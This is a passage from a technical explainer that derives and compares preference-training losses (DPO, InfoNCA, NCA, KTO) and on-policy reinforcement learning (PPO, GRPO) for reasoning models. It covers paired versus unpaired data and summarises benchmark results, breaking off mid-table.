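# Online Reinforcement Learning Compared with DPO, InfoNCA and Other Offline Preference Objectives for Reasoning Models, on Paired and Unpaired Data

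## Preference training, reinforcement learning, and paired and unpaired data

Preference training and reinforcement learning are two ways of improving a large language model after it has learned to predict text. Both use answers to a prompt and judgements of their quality to adjust the model so that good answers become more probable. In preference training, the judgement is usually that one answer is better than another, and developers usually collect the answers before training begins. In reinforcement learning, the judgement is a number called the reward, and the model keeps producing new answers for scoring while it trains. Developers apply both methods to reasoning models, which write out steps before giving a final answer.

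For mathematics and code, a program can judge the response. It compares the final answer with a known result, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. An exact text match would reject 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2, so Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a dedicated checking tool for mathematics in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*.

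Anyone training on such answers has to decide whether each correct answer needs to be paired with an incorrect answer to the same prompt. They also have to decide whether the answers must come from the current model or whether they can use answers sampled earlier. People often conflate these two decisions, and the mathematics below helps distinguish them.

### The shared objective

Treat the language model as a policy, π, meaning a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. Next to it stands a reference model, π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Preference training and reinforcement learning share one goal:

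maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E is the average over prompts and over answers drawn from π, and r is the reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and the coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The first reason is weaker when a program checks the answers, and some recipes for reasoning drop the penalty, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does to encourage exploration.

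The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives line by line. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log( π / π_ref ) − r/β. Now define

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

where the sum runs over every possible answer. Adding and subtracting log Z(x) turns the expression into a KL divergence between π and the distribution π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, minus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

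π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward. Z(x) only rescales the products so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time. The best policy solves it 45% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. The relative probabilities of the correct answers stay the same as in the reference model.

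Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, and there are too many to add up. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, put Llama 3's vocabulary at 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With that vocabulary, the number of possible 1,000-token answers has more than 5,000 digits.

### DPO, and why it needs pairs

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets round the sum. Take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it for the reward:

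r(x, y) = β log( π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Replacing π_best with the policy being trained turns the first term on the right into the implicit reward, written r̂(x, y) below. Anyone with both models can compute it. The second term remains unknown, but it depends only on the prompt.

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of choice. It puts the probability that people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ at σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards enters. Substitute the expression above for each, and β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and vanishes. Maximising the probability of the recorded preferences then gives the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

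L_DPO = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

No reward model is left in it, and nobody has to sample from the policy during training. The gradient is

∇L_DPO = −β · σ( r̂(x, y⁻) − r̂(x, y⁺) ) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

A step against this gradient pushes the better answer's probability up and the worse one's down. The factor in front scales the step and starts at 0.5, because the policy and reference agree and both implicit rewards are zero. It falls to 0.12 when the better answer's implicit reward is higher by 2 and rises to 0.88 when it is lower by 2, so pairs the model still orders wrongly get more weight. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the model could degenerate without this weighting.

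The cancellation works only for two answers to the same prompt. A small calculation shows what goes wrong otherwise. Take β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 or 0, with one hard prompt that the reference model solves 10% of the time and one easy prompt that it solves 90% of the time. The best policy then has these implicit rewards:

| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.75 | 0.05 |
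| Incorrect answer | −0.25 | −0.95 |
| Gap | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap is the same for both prompts and equals the difference in reward, but the individual values differ. Given only a correct answer, one would have to know its prompt's pass rate to tell whether its implicit reward should end up at 0.75 or 0.05. Pairing answers across prompts does not solve this, because the implicit reward of the correct answer to the easy prompt should exceed that of the incorrect answer to the hard prompt by only 0.30.

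So DPO needs pairs, and other losses deal with the missing constant differently. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) proposed InfoNCA and NCA in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*. InfoNCA compares any number of scored answers to one prompt, while NCA sets the absolute implicit reward of each answer. *KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable.

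When a program grades the answers, developers have to build the pairs themselves. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled several answers per prompt, then paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. They also note that DPO has no theoretical guarantee of how much lowering its loss raises the expected reward. An advantage of DPO is that its loss does not depend on how the answers were produced, so they can come from another model.

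### PPO and GRPO

On-policy reinforcement learning optimizes the same objective using the current model's own answers. A checker or reward model scores each answer, and the update raises or lowers each token's probability in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected outcome.

Proximal policy optimisation, PPO, normally learns it. A second network, the value function, trains alongside the policy and estimates the reward still to come at every token. PPO also limits how far each batch of answers can move the policy. Let ρ be the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

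min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds ρ inside the stated range. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, this removes the incentive to push the ratio outside that range. With ε at 0.2, say, an update gains nothing from making a good token more than 20% likelier than it was. Clipping also lets PPO take a few update steps on one batch before the answers become too old to use.

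The value function is expensive. It is typically about as large as the policy itself, and it is hard to train well when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) therefore introduced group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, which does without one. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and judges each against the others:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

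Every token of answer i receives the same advantage A_i. The clipping is the same as in PPO, but the KL penalty is in the loss instead of the reward. In the original experiments, G was 64, a learned reward model scored the answers, and the policy was updated once after each round of sampling.

The formula simplifies when answers are scored only as right or wrong. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a correct answer's advantage is then the square root of the ratio of wrong to right answers in the group. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is √7, about 2.65, and each of the seven wrong answers gets −0.38. With four of each, the advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare correct answer, even if the model reached it by guessing.

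In GRPO, if all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. PPO can still produce a nonzero advantage in these cases. If its value function expects a 30% chance of success on a prompt and the answer fails, the answer gets a negative advantage regardless of the other answers. If the value function has correctly learned to expect failure, though, the advantage is near zero. Xin (2026) notes in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* that a KL penalty still produces a gradient when all of GRPO's advantages are zero, but this gradient only pulls the policy towards the reference model.

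### Pairing and freshness are separate questions

Paired data are prompts that each come with at least one better and one worse answer. Unpaired data are single answers, each with a label or score, and the dataset may not include a better or worse answer to the same prompt. Whether a dataset is paired does not depend on when its answers were written.

On-policy data are answers sampled from the current version of the model in training. Lanchantin and colleagues vary how current the answers are by changing the number of update steps between refreshes of the model that generates them. Offline training never refreshes that model, online training refreshes it at every step, and their semi-online runs refresh it every 5, 10 or 100 steps. Offline answers may well come from the starting model, which makes them on-policy at the first update and increasingly outdated after it. They may also come from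 other models and never be on-policy. Lambert mentions two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the better answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the worse ones from one with 0.6 billion.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, likewise file the form of the feedback and the choice between offline and online learning under separate headings. Crossing the two gives four cells, with a familiar method in each:

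| | Usually offline | Usually online |
|---|---|---|
| Needs better and worse answers to the same prompt | DPO | GRPO |
| Can use a single scored answer | KTO | PPO with a learned value function |

Each method's row in the table follows from its formula. GRPO is in the upper row because it gets a reward signal only from a mixed group, which has at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The columns mostly reflect common practice. A developer can use the DPO loss with fresh pairs sampled at every step, as several of the experiments in later sections do.

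A comparison of offline DPO with PPO changes the pairing, the freshness of the data and the loss all at once, so we can't tell from a win for PPO which of them mattered. Some experiments isolate one. *DeepSeekMath* reports a test of rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains on the model's correct answers and so needs no pairs. One run used answers from the starting model and the other used answers from the current one. The two runs performed about equally early in training, while the two models were still nearly the same. The run on fresh answers was clearly ahead later, so freshness helped in this case even without pairs.

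### How much data pairing costs

Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability p, its pass rate, and a developer samples K independent answers. All of them are correct with probability p^K and all are incorrect with probability (1 − p)^K. Whatever remains is the chance of a mixed group:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

| Pass rate p | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 | >0.99 | >0.99 |
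| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.81 | >0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The formula is symmetric, so it is as hard to get a pair from a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time as from one that it solves 10% of the time. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of 8 or 16 as usual, and uses the complement of this formula to decide which problems are too easy or too hard for GRPO. At those sizes, pairing wastes very few samples on problems of medium difficulty, but it wastes most of them on a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts.

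Real training sets produce more one-sided groups, in which the answers are all correct or all incorrect, than their average pass rate suggests. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that variation in difficulty between prompts can only raise the share of these groups. For a prompt with pass rate p, a group of K answers is one-sided with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K. This function is convex in p, so its average over many prompts is never below its value at the average p. They measured the effect with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The mean pass rate of 0.325 predicts that 56% of groups of two will be one-sided, but the measured share was 90%, because the model never solved 57.5% of the prompts and always solved another 22.5%.

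Larger groups help less than the formula suggests, for the same reason. Xin sampled 24,998 groups of eight from a much smaller Qwen model on three mathematics datasets, and about 65% were one-sided, compared with the 9% that the formula gives for the mean pass rate. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped roughly half of the prompts in each batch when working with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition-style problems. Half to two thirds seems a fair guess for an unfiltered set of mathematics problems, though the share depends heavily on how well the problems suit the model.

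The effect on the trained model is harder to establish. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems for which the model gives no correct answer and the model's performance during GRPO training. This is weak evidence of harm, since a worse model will fail more problems anyway.

Nie and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They still used fresh answers but replaced the group-relative advantage with a fixed one, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, which doesn't require a group to contain both. With groups of four, average accuracy on GSM8K reached 73.8%, against 28.4% for a standard group-relative version and 25.5% before training. With groups of eight, the gap narrowed to 85.8% against 81.7%. The fixed rule also weights the answers in mixed groups differently, so discarded groups may not explain the whole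 gap, and the test covered only one model, trained for 200 steps, on one fairly easy benchmark. Still, the standard version's improvement with groups of eight is what one would expect if one-sided groups were the main problem with groups of four.

Developers can also get paired data by sampling more. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until it has enough groups that contain both correct and incorrect responses, and trains only on those. This avoids running updates on the rejected groups, but developers still have to generate and check them.

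Pairing discards wrong answers to problems that the model always fails and right answers to problems that it always solves. It rarely discards a correct answer to a hard problem, because such an answer almost always has incorrect ones beside it. This holds when developers can sample several answers to every prompt. However, a log of past work may contain only one marked answer per prompt, and at K = 1 the formula gives zero for every pass rate. Neither DPO nor GRPO can get any reward signal from such data.

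## InfoNCA and NCA: how they extend DPO to many answers, and what they do with one

DPO compares two answers at a time, but some datasets have more than two per prompt. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various language models, and GPT-4 rated every answer from 0 to 10. The developers of the chat model Zephyr adapted it for DPO by keeping the best answer to each prompt and one of the others at random. This discards two answers per prompt and uses the ratings of the remaining two only to determine which is better. InfoNCA and NCA, which Chen and colleagues released in February 2024 and presented at NeurIPS that year, use all the answers and their scores.

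Both losses come from noise contrastive estimation, which fits a probability model by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. Statisticians devised it for models whose probabilities they could not normalise, and Z(x) poses the same difficulty here. The "real data" are answers from the best policy, and the "noise" is answers from the reference model.

### InfoNCA: finding the odd one out

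One of K answers to a prompt comes from π_best, and the other K − 1 come from π_ref. The answers are in random order, and the task is to identify the one from π_best.

If answer i was the one drawn from π_best, the probability of the whole set is π_best(y_i|x) times the reference probabilities of the other answers. This equals the ratio π_best(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x) times the product of all K reference probabilities, and that product is the same for every i. Since each position was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule implies that the probability that answer i came from π_best is its ratio divided by the sum of all K ratios.

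The previous section showed that each ratio equals the exponential of the scaled reward, divided by Z(x). Chen and colleagues write the scaling coefficient as α, so the ratio is exp(r/α) / Z(x). Every ratio for a prompt contains the same Z(x), so it cancels, and the probability that answer i is the odd one out is

w_i = exp( r_i/α ) / Σ_j exp( r_j/α )

This is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The w_i are the labels. The model's own guess has the same form, with its implicit reward r̂_i in place of r_i/α, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

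L_InfoNCA = −Σ_i w_i · log( exp(r̂_i) / Σ_j exp(r̂_j) )

Nobody can sample from π_best, but Chen and colleagues prove that training can instead take all K answers from the reference model and weight them using the labels. The theory therefore calls for answers from the frozen starting model, which a developer can sample once.

The loss is lowest when the predictions match the labels, which happens when r̂_i − r̂_j = (r_i − r_j)/α for every two answers. Adding the same constant to all the implicit rewards for a prompt does not change the loss.

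InfoNCA and NCA use two coefficients for what DPO does with β alone. The new coefficient α scales the rewards in the data, β still scales the implicit reward, and their product αβ sets how far the best policy moves from the reference model. The derivation above assumes β = 1.

To recover DPO, set K = 2 and let α shrink towards zero. The better answer's label goes to 1 and the worse one's to 0, and the loss becomes

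−log( exp(r̂⁺) / ( exp(r̂⁺) + exp(r̂⁻) ) ) = −log σ( r̂⁺ − r̂⁻ )

At K = 2 and α = 1, InfoNCA's label for the first answer is σ(r_1 − r_2), the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer it. The InfoNCA loss is therefore exactly DPO's loss averaged over many people's votes on the same pair. These soft labels give the gap between the model's rewards for the two answers a definite target. When a pair has only one recorded verdict, DPO gives the preferred answer a label of 1, which no finite gap can match, so training can always lower the loss by widening the gap.

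Matching InfoNCA's labels gives the correct differences between answers for any number of answers K of at least 2, so a poor estimate of Z(x) only changes how much weight each set of answers gets. Chen and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic about small K when they say that more answers per prompt reduce the objective's bias because the sum in the labels estimates Z(x). Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, had already proved a similar result for the general method, showing that its ranking version converges to the right conditional distribution with any fixed number of noise samples. More answers may still help in practice, since they provide more comparisons.

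### NCA: judging one answer at a time

NCA starts from a simpler task. Toss a fair coin and take a single answer from π_best or from π_ref. Given the answer, which model produced it? Bayes' rule puts the probability of π_best at

π_best / ( π_best + π_ref )

If the model's exp(r̂) stands in for the ratio π_best/π_ref, this probability becomes exp(r̂) / (1 + exp(r̂)), or σ(r̂). There is no second answer, so nothing cancels. To classify correctly, the implicit reward must equal the logarithm of the ratio itself:

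r̂(x, y) = r(x, y)/α − log Z(x)

The corresponding loss for one answer from the reference model is

−( exp(r/α) / Z(x) ) · log σ(r̂) − log σ(−r̂)

The first term pushes the answer's probability up, more strongly for a higher reward. The second pushes it down with the same strength for every answer. But Z(x) is back, and someone has to supply it. Chen and colleagues estimate it as the average of exp(r_j/α) over the K answers in the dataset to the same prompt. The weight on the first term then becomes K·w_i, with the same labels as before, and dividing by K and summing gives the loss that they use:

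L_NCA = −Σ_i [ w_i · log σ(r̂_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−r̂_i) ]

So NCA's theory concerns single answers, but its practical loss depends on a group of them. Researchers had already met a related problem in noise contrastive estimation more generally. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022) recounts that the binary form works well for modelling a single distribution, and that researchers proposed the ranking form for conditional models, where each input has its own normaliser. A language model is conditional in this sense because each prompt has its own Z(x).

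### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four answers, one of them correct, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and let α = 1 and β = 1. The correct answer's label is e/(e + 3), or 0.475, and each wrong answer's label is 1/(e + 3), or 0.175.

To find NCA's minimum, set the derivative of the loss with respect to r̂_i to zero:

w_i · ( 1 − σ(r̂_i) ) = σ(r̂_i) / K

Dividing both sides by 1 − σ(r̂_i) and multiplying by K gives exp(r̂_i) = K·w_i, so r̂_i = log(K·w_i). For the correct answer, r̂_i should end at log(4 × 0.475), about +0.64, and for each wrong answer at log(4 × 0.175), about −0.36.

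| | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| First push on the implicit reward, InfoNCA | +0.225 | −0.075 |
| First push on the implicit reward, NCA | +0.113 | −0.038 |
| Implicit reward at the minimum, InfoNCA | 1 above the wrong answers | any value |
| Implicit reward at the minimum, NCA | +0.64 | −0.36 |

At the first update, the InfoNCA and NCA gradients point in the same direction, but NCA's is half as large. This holds for any rewards because every implicit reward starts at zero, where the weight on answer i's gradient is w_i − 1/K for InfoNCA and half that for NCA. The directions can differ only after the model has changed.

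The InfoNCA loss is the same when the implicit rewards are +0.64 for the correct answer and −0.36 for the wrong ones as when they are −4 and −5. In the second case, the correct answer has less than 2% of its original probability, and the wrong answers have even less. The lost probability has gone to unscored answers outside the group. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They explain that probabilities tend to drift downwards because, before this stage of training, the answers in the dataset are far more probable than meaningless text, so their probabilities have much more room to fall than to rise. NCA resists this drift because, when all four implicit rewards are well below zero, its first term outweighs its second and pushes the correct answer's probability strongly back up.

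NCA's target for the best answer in a group is never negative, because the largest of K labels is at least 1/K. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the likelihood of the preferred answers rose under NCA and fell under InfoNCA and DPO.

If training covered every possible answer, InfoNCA and NCA would lead to the same policy. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so they cannot all fall together. Drift is possible because training uses only four answers, a tiny sample of the possible ones.

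In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) object to matching labels at all. They argue that a version of InfoNCA without a reference model stops improving once its predictions equal the labels, which can leave substantial probability on bad answers. In the example above, each wrong answer has a label of 0.175. Lowering α to 0.1 mostly removes this problem, because each wrong answer's label falls below 0.0001, but it also raises the target gap from 1 to 10, which makes the loss behave more like DPO's.

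### Lone answers and one-sided groups

Chen and colleagues define the InfoNCA and NCA losses for more than one answer per prompt (K > 1). The results here come from applying their formulas to other cases, not from their experiments.

With only one answer (K = 1), the softmax is always 1. The InfoNCA loss is then −1 · log 1 = 0 for every policy, so the answer has no effect on training.

NCA's label is also 1, whatever the score, and the loss becomes

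−log σ(r̂) − log σ(−r̂)

This loss is lowest at r̂ = 0, where the policy gives the answer the same probability as the reference model does. The score drops out because Z(x) is now estimated from this answer alone, as exp(r/α), which cancels the same term in the numerator, so a correct proof and a wrong one have the same effect. Since training starts at r̂ = 0, a dataset made up only of lone answers would not change the model. In a dataset that also contains larger groups, lone answers would hold good and bad answers alike near their original probabilities.

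When all K answers in a group have the same reward, every label is 1/K. The InfoNCA loss is then lowest when the implicit rewards are all equal, whatever their value, and the NCA loss is lowest when they are all zero. Both losses are calculated the same way whether four answers are all correct or all incorrect, so neither method learns whether the answers were good. GRPO gets no reward signal from such groups either. InfoNCA and NCA can still produce a gradient from them later in training, but it only makes the implicit rewards more equal in InfoNCA or moves them back toward zero in NCA.

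For InfoNCA this evening-out is harmless in principle, because the best policy does give equally good answers the same implicit reward. For NCA it introduces an error. Consider a prompt that the reference model solves 10% of the time, again with α = β = 1, and suppose a developer draws many groups of four answers. About 66% of the groups contain no correct answer, and each of these pulls the implicit reward of its wrong answers towards zero. Averaging the labels over all possible groups gives the point at which the NCA loss is lowest overall:

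| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.84 | −0.16 | 1.00 |
| NCA, with Z(x) estimated from groups of four | 0.57 | −0.09 | 0.66 |
| InfoNCA | not fixed | not fixed | 1.00 |

NCA loses about a third of the gap between right and wrong answers. This error shrinks as the group size K grows, so NCA needs a large group more than InfoNCA does to get an accurate normaliser.

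Guo and colleagues describe NCA as incompatible with binary feedback, by which they mean single answers marked desirable or undesirable. This is consistent with the algebra, because NCA requires a group of answers to each prompt. It can still use scores of 1 and 0 as long as both occur within the group.

### Getting the normaliser from somewhere else

NCA could learn from a lone answer if Z(x) came from outside the group. With scores of 1 and 0 this takes only the reference model's pass rate p, because

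Z(x) = 1 − p + p · exp(1/α)

This information was missing from the previous section's example of a hard and an easy prompt. With it, the model changes a lot after succeeding on a hard problem or failing on an easy one, and very little after the expected outcomes, which are failure on the hard problem and success on the easy one. An outside estimate of Z(x) would not help InfoNCA learn from a single answer, because its loss is then zero whatever the value of Z(x).

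This resembles the role of PPO's value function. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) states that log Z(x) multiplied by the KL coefficient is the value of the prompt under the penalised objective. Some offline methods train a second network to predict it, but the paper's method estimates it directly from observed rewards.

To measure a pass rate, a developer still has to sample several answers from the reference model and check them, but only once, before training. The samples need not include a correct answer. If the reference model fails a problem in all 16 attempts and a textbook supplies one correct solution, the estimate of Z(x) is 1, and NCA with this estimate would push the textbook solution towards an implicit reward of 1/α.

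Estimates of Z(x) from samples can be very noisy. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that Z(x) depends only on how the reference model's rewards are distributed, and that rare high rewards dominate it when the coefficient is small. For rewards that follow a standard normal distribution and a coefficient of 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take around 10^40 samples. The problem is less extreme with right-or-wrong scores, but the estimate can still be far off. If the true pass rate is 1% and α = 0.1, Z(x) is about 221. There is an 85% chance that 16 samples contain no correct answer, in which case the estimate is 1 and a correct answer's target is 10 instead of 4.6. At α = 1, the same samples would shift the target by only 0.02.

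Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating the normaliser by changing the reward. They replace each answer's score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are rare, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normaliser is β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, where β is the KL coefficient. Their method, QRPO, then uses a squared error to train the implicit reward of each single answer towards its quantile minus a known constant. The quantiles are not evenly spread when only two scores are possible, and Matrenok and colleagues give a separate calculation for that case.

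On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average from 20.9% to 32.7%, and DPO raised it to 30.2%. The reported uncertainties are 1.0 and 1.4 points, so QRPO's lead is modest. Still, the result shows that a loss on single scored answers can at least match DPO on code when the normaliser is known. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone gave 18.8%, slightly below the starting model.

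### The UltraFeedback experiments

Chen and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already tuned to follow instructions and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback. They tested it on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4. MT-Bench grades answers in short conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 rates the model's answer above a baseline's.

The starting model scored 6.45 on MT-Bench. DPO, on the best answer and one random other, raised this to 7.34. NCA with all four answers reached 7.52, and InfoNCA reached 7.63. To find out how much the additional answers contributed, Chen and colleagues kept the best answer to each prompt and varied the number of others:

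| | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, MT-Bench | 7.38 | 7.59 | 7.63 |
| NCA, MT-Bench | 7.32 | 7.33 | 7.52 |
| InfoNCA, AlpacaEval (%) | 90.7 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| NCA, AlpacaEval (%) | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

With two answers, InfoNCA scores almost the same as DPO on MT-Bench, as expected if the losses are nearly identical. Most of its advantage over DPO therefore seems to come from the third and fourth answers. These are worse than the best answer, which DPO already had, so this is evidence against the common assumption that only the best answer in a dataset matters. However, the improvements are small, and they are inconsistent on AlpacaEval.

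The ratings probably contributed little beyond identifying the best answer. The default α was 0.01, and Chen and colleagues found that small values tended to give higher scores. If the ratings enter the loss unscaled, as in their pseudocode, an answer rated half a point above another gets a label e^50 times as large. The best answer's label is then almost 1, and the loss hardly distinguishes between the other answers, even if one is rated 7 and another 2.

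The default β was also 0.01, which makes the minima in the worked example unreachable. An implicit reward of 0.64 would require the policy to make an answer e^64 times as probable as the reference model does, which no policy could do for a large share of its answers. One pass over the data ends long before any minimum, so at these settings the losses matter for the direction in which they push the model.

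Chen and colleagues tried two ways of training DPO on all four answers, and both fell short of InfoNCA and NCA. Pairing the best answer with each of the other three helped somewhat compared with using a single pair, but adding up the losses for all six possible pairs made results worse. They argue that InfoNCA and NCA did better because their losses provably lead to the best policy in ideal conditions, while the combined DPO losses do not.

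The gradients may explain more specifically why DPO failed with all six pairs. At the first update, with a very small α, InfoNCA raises the likelihood of the best answer and lowers that of the other three equally. DPO does the same, in exactly the same proportions, when it pairs the best answer with each of the others. With all six pairs, DPO also raises the likelihood of the second-best answer, because that answer is preferred in two of its three pairs. Much of the training then goes into ordering mediocre answers. This does not explain why DPO with three pairs trailed InfoNCA, since those two should start out alike.

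Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, repeated the comparison on UltraFeedback with two base models and got a different ranking. They used AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's liking for long answers, and Arena-Hard, another benchmark on which a model judges the answers:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
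|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 16.6 | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO on all pairs | 14.9 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B, InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 16.9 | 18.5 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO on all pairs | 16.3 | 13.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, InfoNCA | 15.9 | 14.8 | 7.6 |

InfoNCA beat DPO only on MT-Bench with the Mistral model, the combination closest to the original experiment. Gupta and colleagues were promoting their own method, which contrasts the above-average answers as a set with the whole group, so they had less reason to get the best results from InfoNCA. Still, their method, which also uses every answer, beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both models (18.4% each time). The additional answers can evidently help, but InfoNCA does not reliably benefit from them.

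Guo and colleagues, who were also proposing a rival method, retested NCA. Using four answers instead of two improved its scores on all four benchmarks in this comparison, by between 0.2 and 2.3 points. Against DPO on pairs, with the best β for each, NCA did better on MT-Bench (6.03 against 5.52) and at following precise instructions (26.4% against 19.2% on IFEval). It did worse on AlpacaEval 2 and on ARC, a set of science questions. The choice between DPO and NCA for general chat therefore depends on the benchmark. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend NCA mainly for mathematics and code, where they found a much larger difference.

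The evidence for NCA's stability is stronger than the evidence for its scores. Chen and colleagues trained models over a grid of values for α and β, and NCA's results varied less than InfoNCA's. DPO could fail badly when the policy moved far from its starting point, and it sometimes collapsed at particular settings, which they did not see with NCA. Neither NCA nor InfoNCA worked without the reference model. When they replaced the log-ratio in the implicit reward with the policy's log-probability alone, MT-Bench scores fell to 5.82 for NCA and 4.65 for InfoNCA, both below the starting model's 6.45. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's answers as a regulariser raised the scores to 6.88 for NCA and 7.15 for InfoNCA, still lower than with a reference model.

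## DPO, KTO and NCA trained on the same reasoning data

Chen and colleagues recommend NCA for mathematics and code based on experiments with UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems with correct and incorrect answers. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced the dataset in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* and used it to compare DPO, KTO and NCA. Both studies kept the training answers fixed and changed only the loss, so they do not test the effect of pairing answers or of generating new ones during training.

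### The UltraInteract dataset

UltraInteract has about 86,000 prompts and 220,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Yuan and colleagues took the problems from 12 existing datasets in mathematics, programming and logic, selecting ones that GPT-3.5 Turbo fails to solve. Each prompt has a tree of attempts. A model writes a solution, often with Python code, and an interpreter runs the code and reports whether the answer is right. If it is wrong, GPT-4 points out the errors and the model tries again. A branch ends when an attempt is correct or after five turns, and each turn can supply a pair.

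GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote most of the correct answers. If none of its 20 samples was correct, Yuan and colleagues moved on to more expensive models, up to GPT-4 Turbo. For problems still unsolved, they gave the model the reference solution and had it write a correct answer from that. The incorrect answer in each pair came from one of four open models, picked at random.

Both answers in each pair are therefore off-policy, and they come from different models. A model trained only to separate correct from incorrect answers could do so partly by learning the style of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yuan and colleagues excluded answers with Python syntax errors to limit such shortcuts, but other differences in style remain.

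### The results

Yuan and colleagues trained two Eurus models, from Mistral 7B and CodeLlama 70B. They first fine-tuned both on UltraInteract's correct answers, then applied each preference loss for one pass over a mix of UltraInteract pairs and 340,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Only about 39% of the pairs concerned reasoning. The table groups their 12 benchmarks by type. The overall average also includes one general reasoning test and one instruction-following test.

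| Model and loss | Code (3 tests) | Mathematics (5 tests) | Multi-turn (2 tests) | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, supervised only | 44.9 | 54.2 | 21.9 | 46.5 |
| 7B, DPO | 37.0 | 52.5 | 26.5 | 44.5 |
| 7B, KTO | 44.5 | 55.6 | 31.4 | 48.8 |
| 7B, NCA | 43.4 | 56.0 | 30.0 | 48.1 |
| 70B, supervised only | 61.0 | 60.3 | 36.0 | 57.1 |
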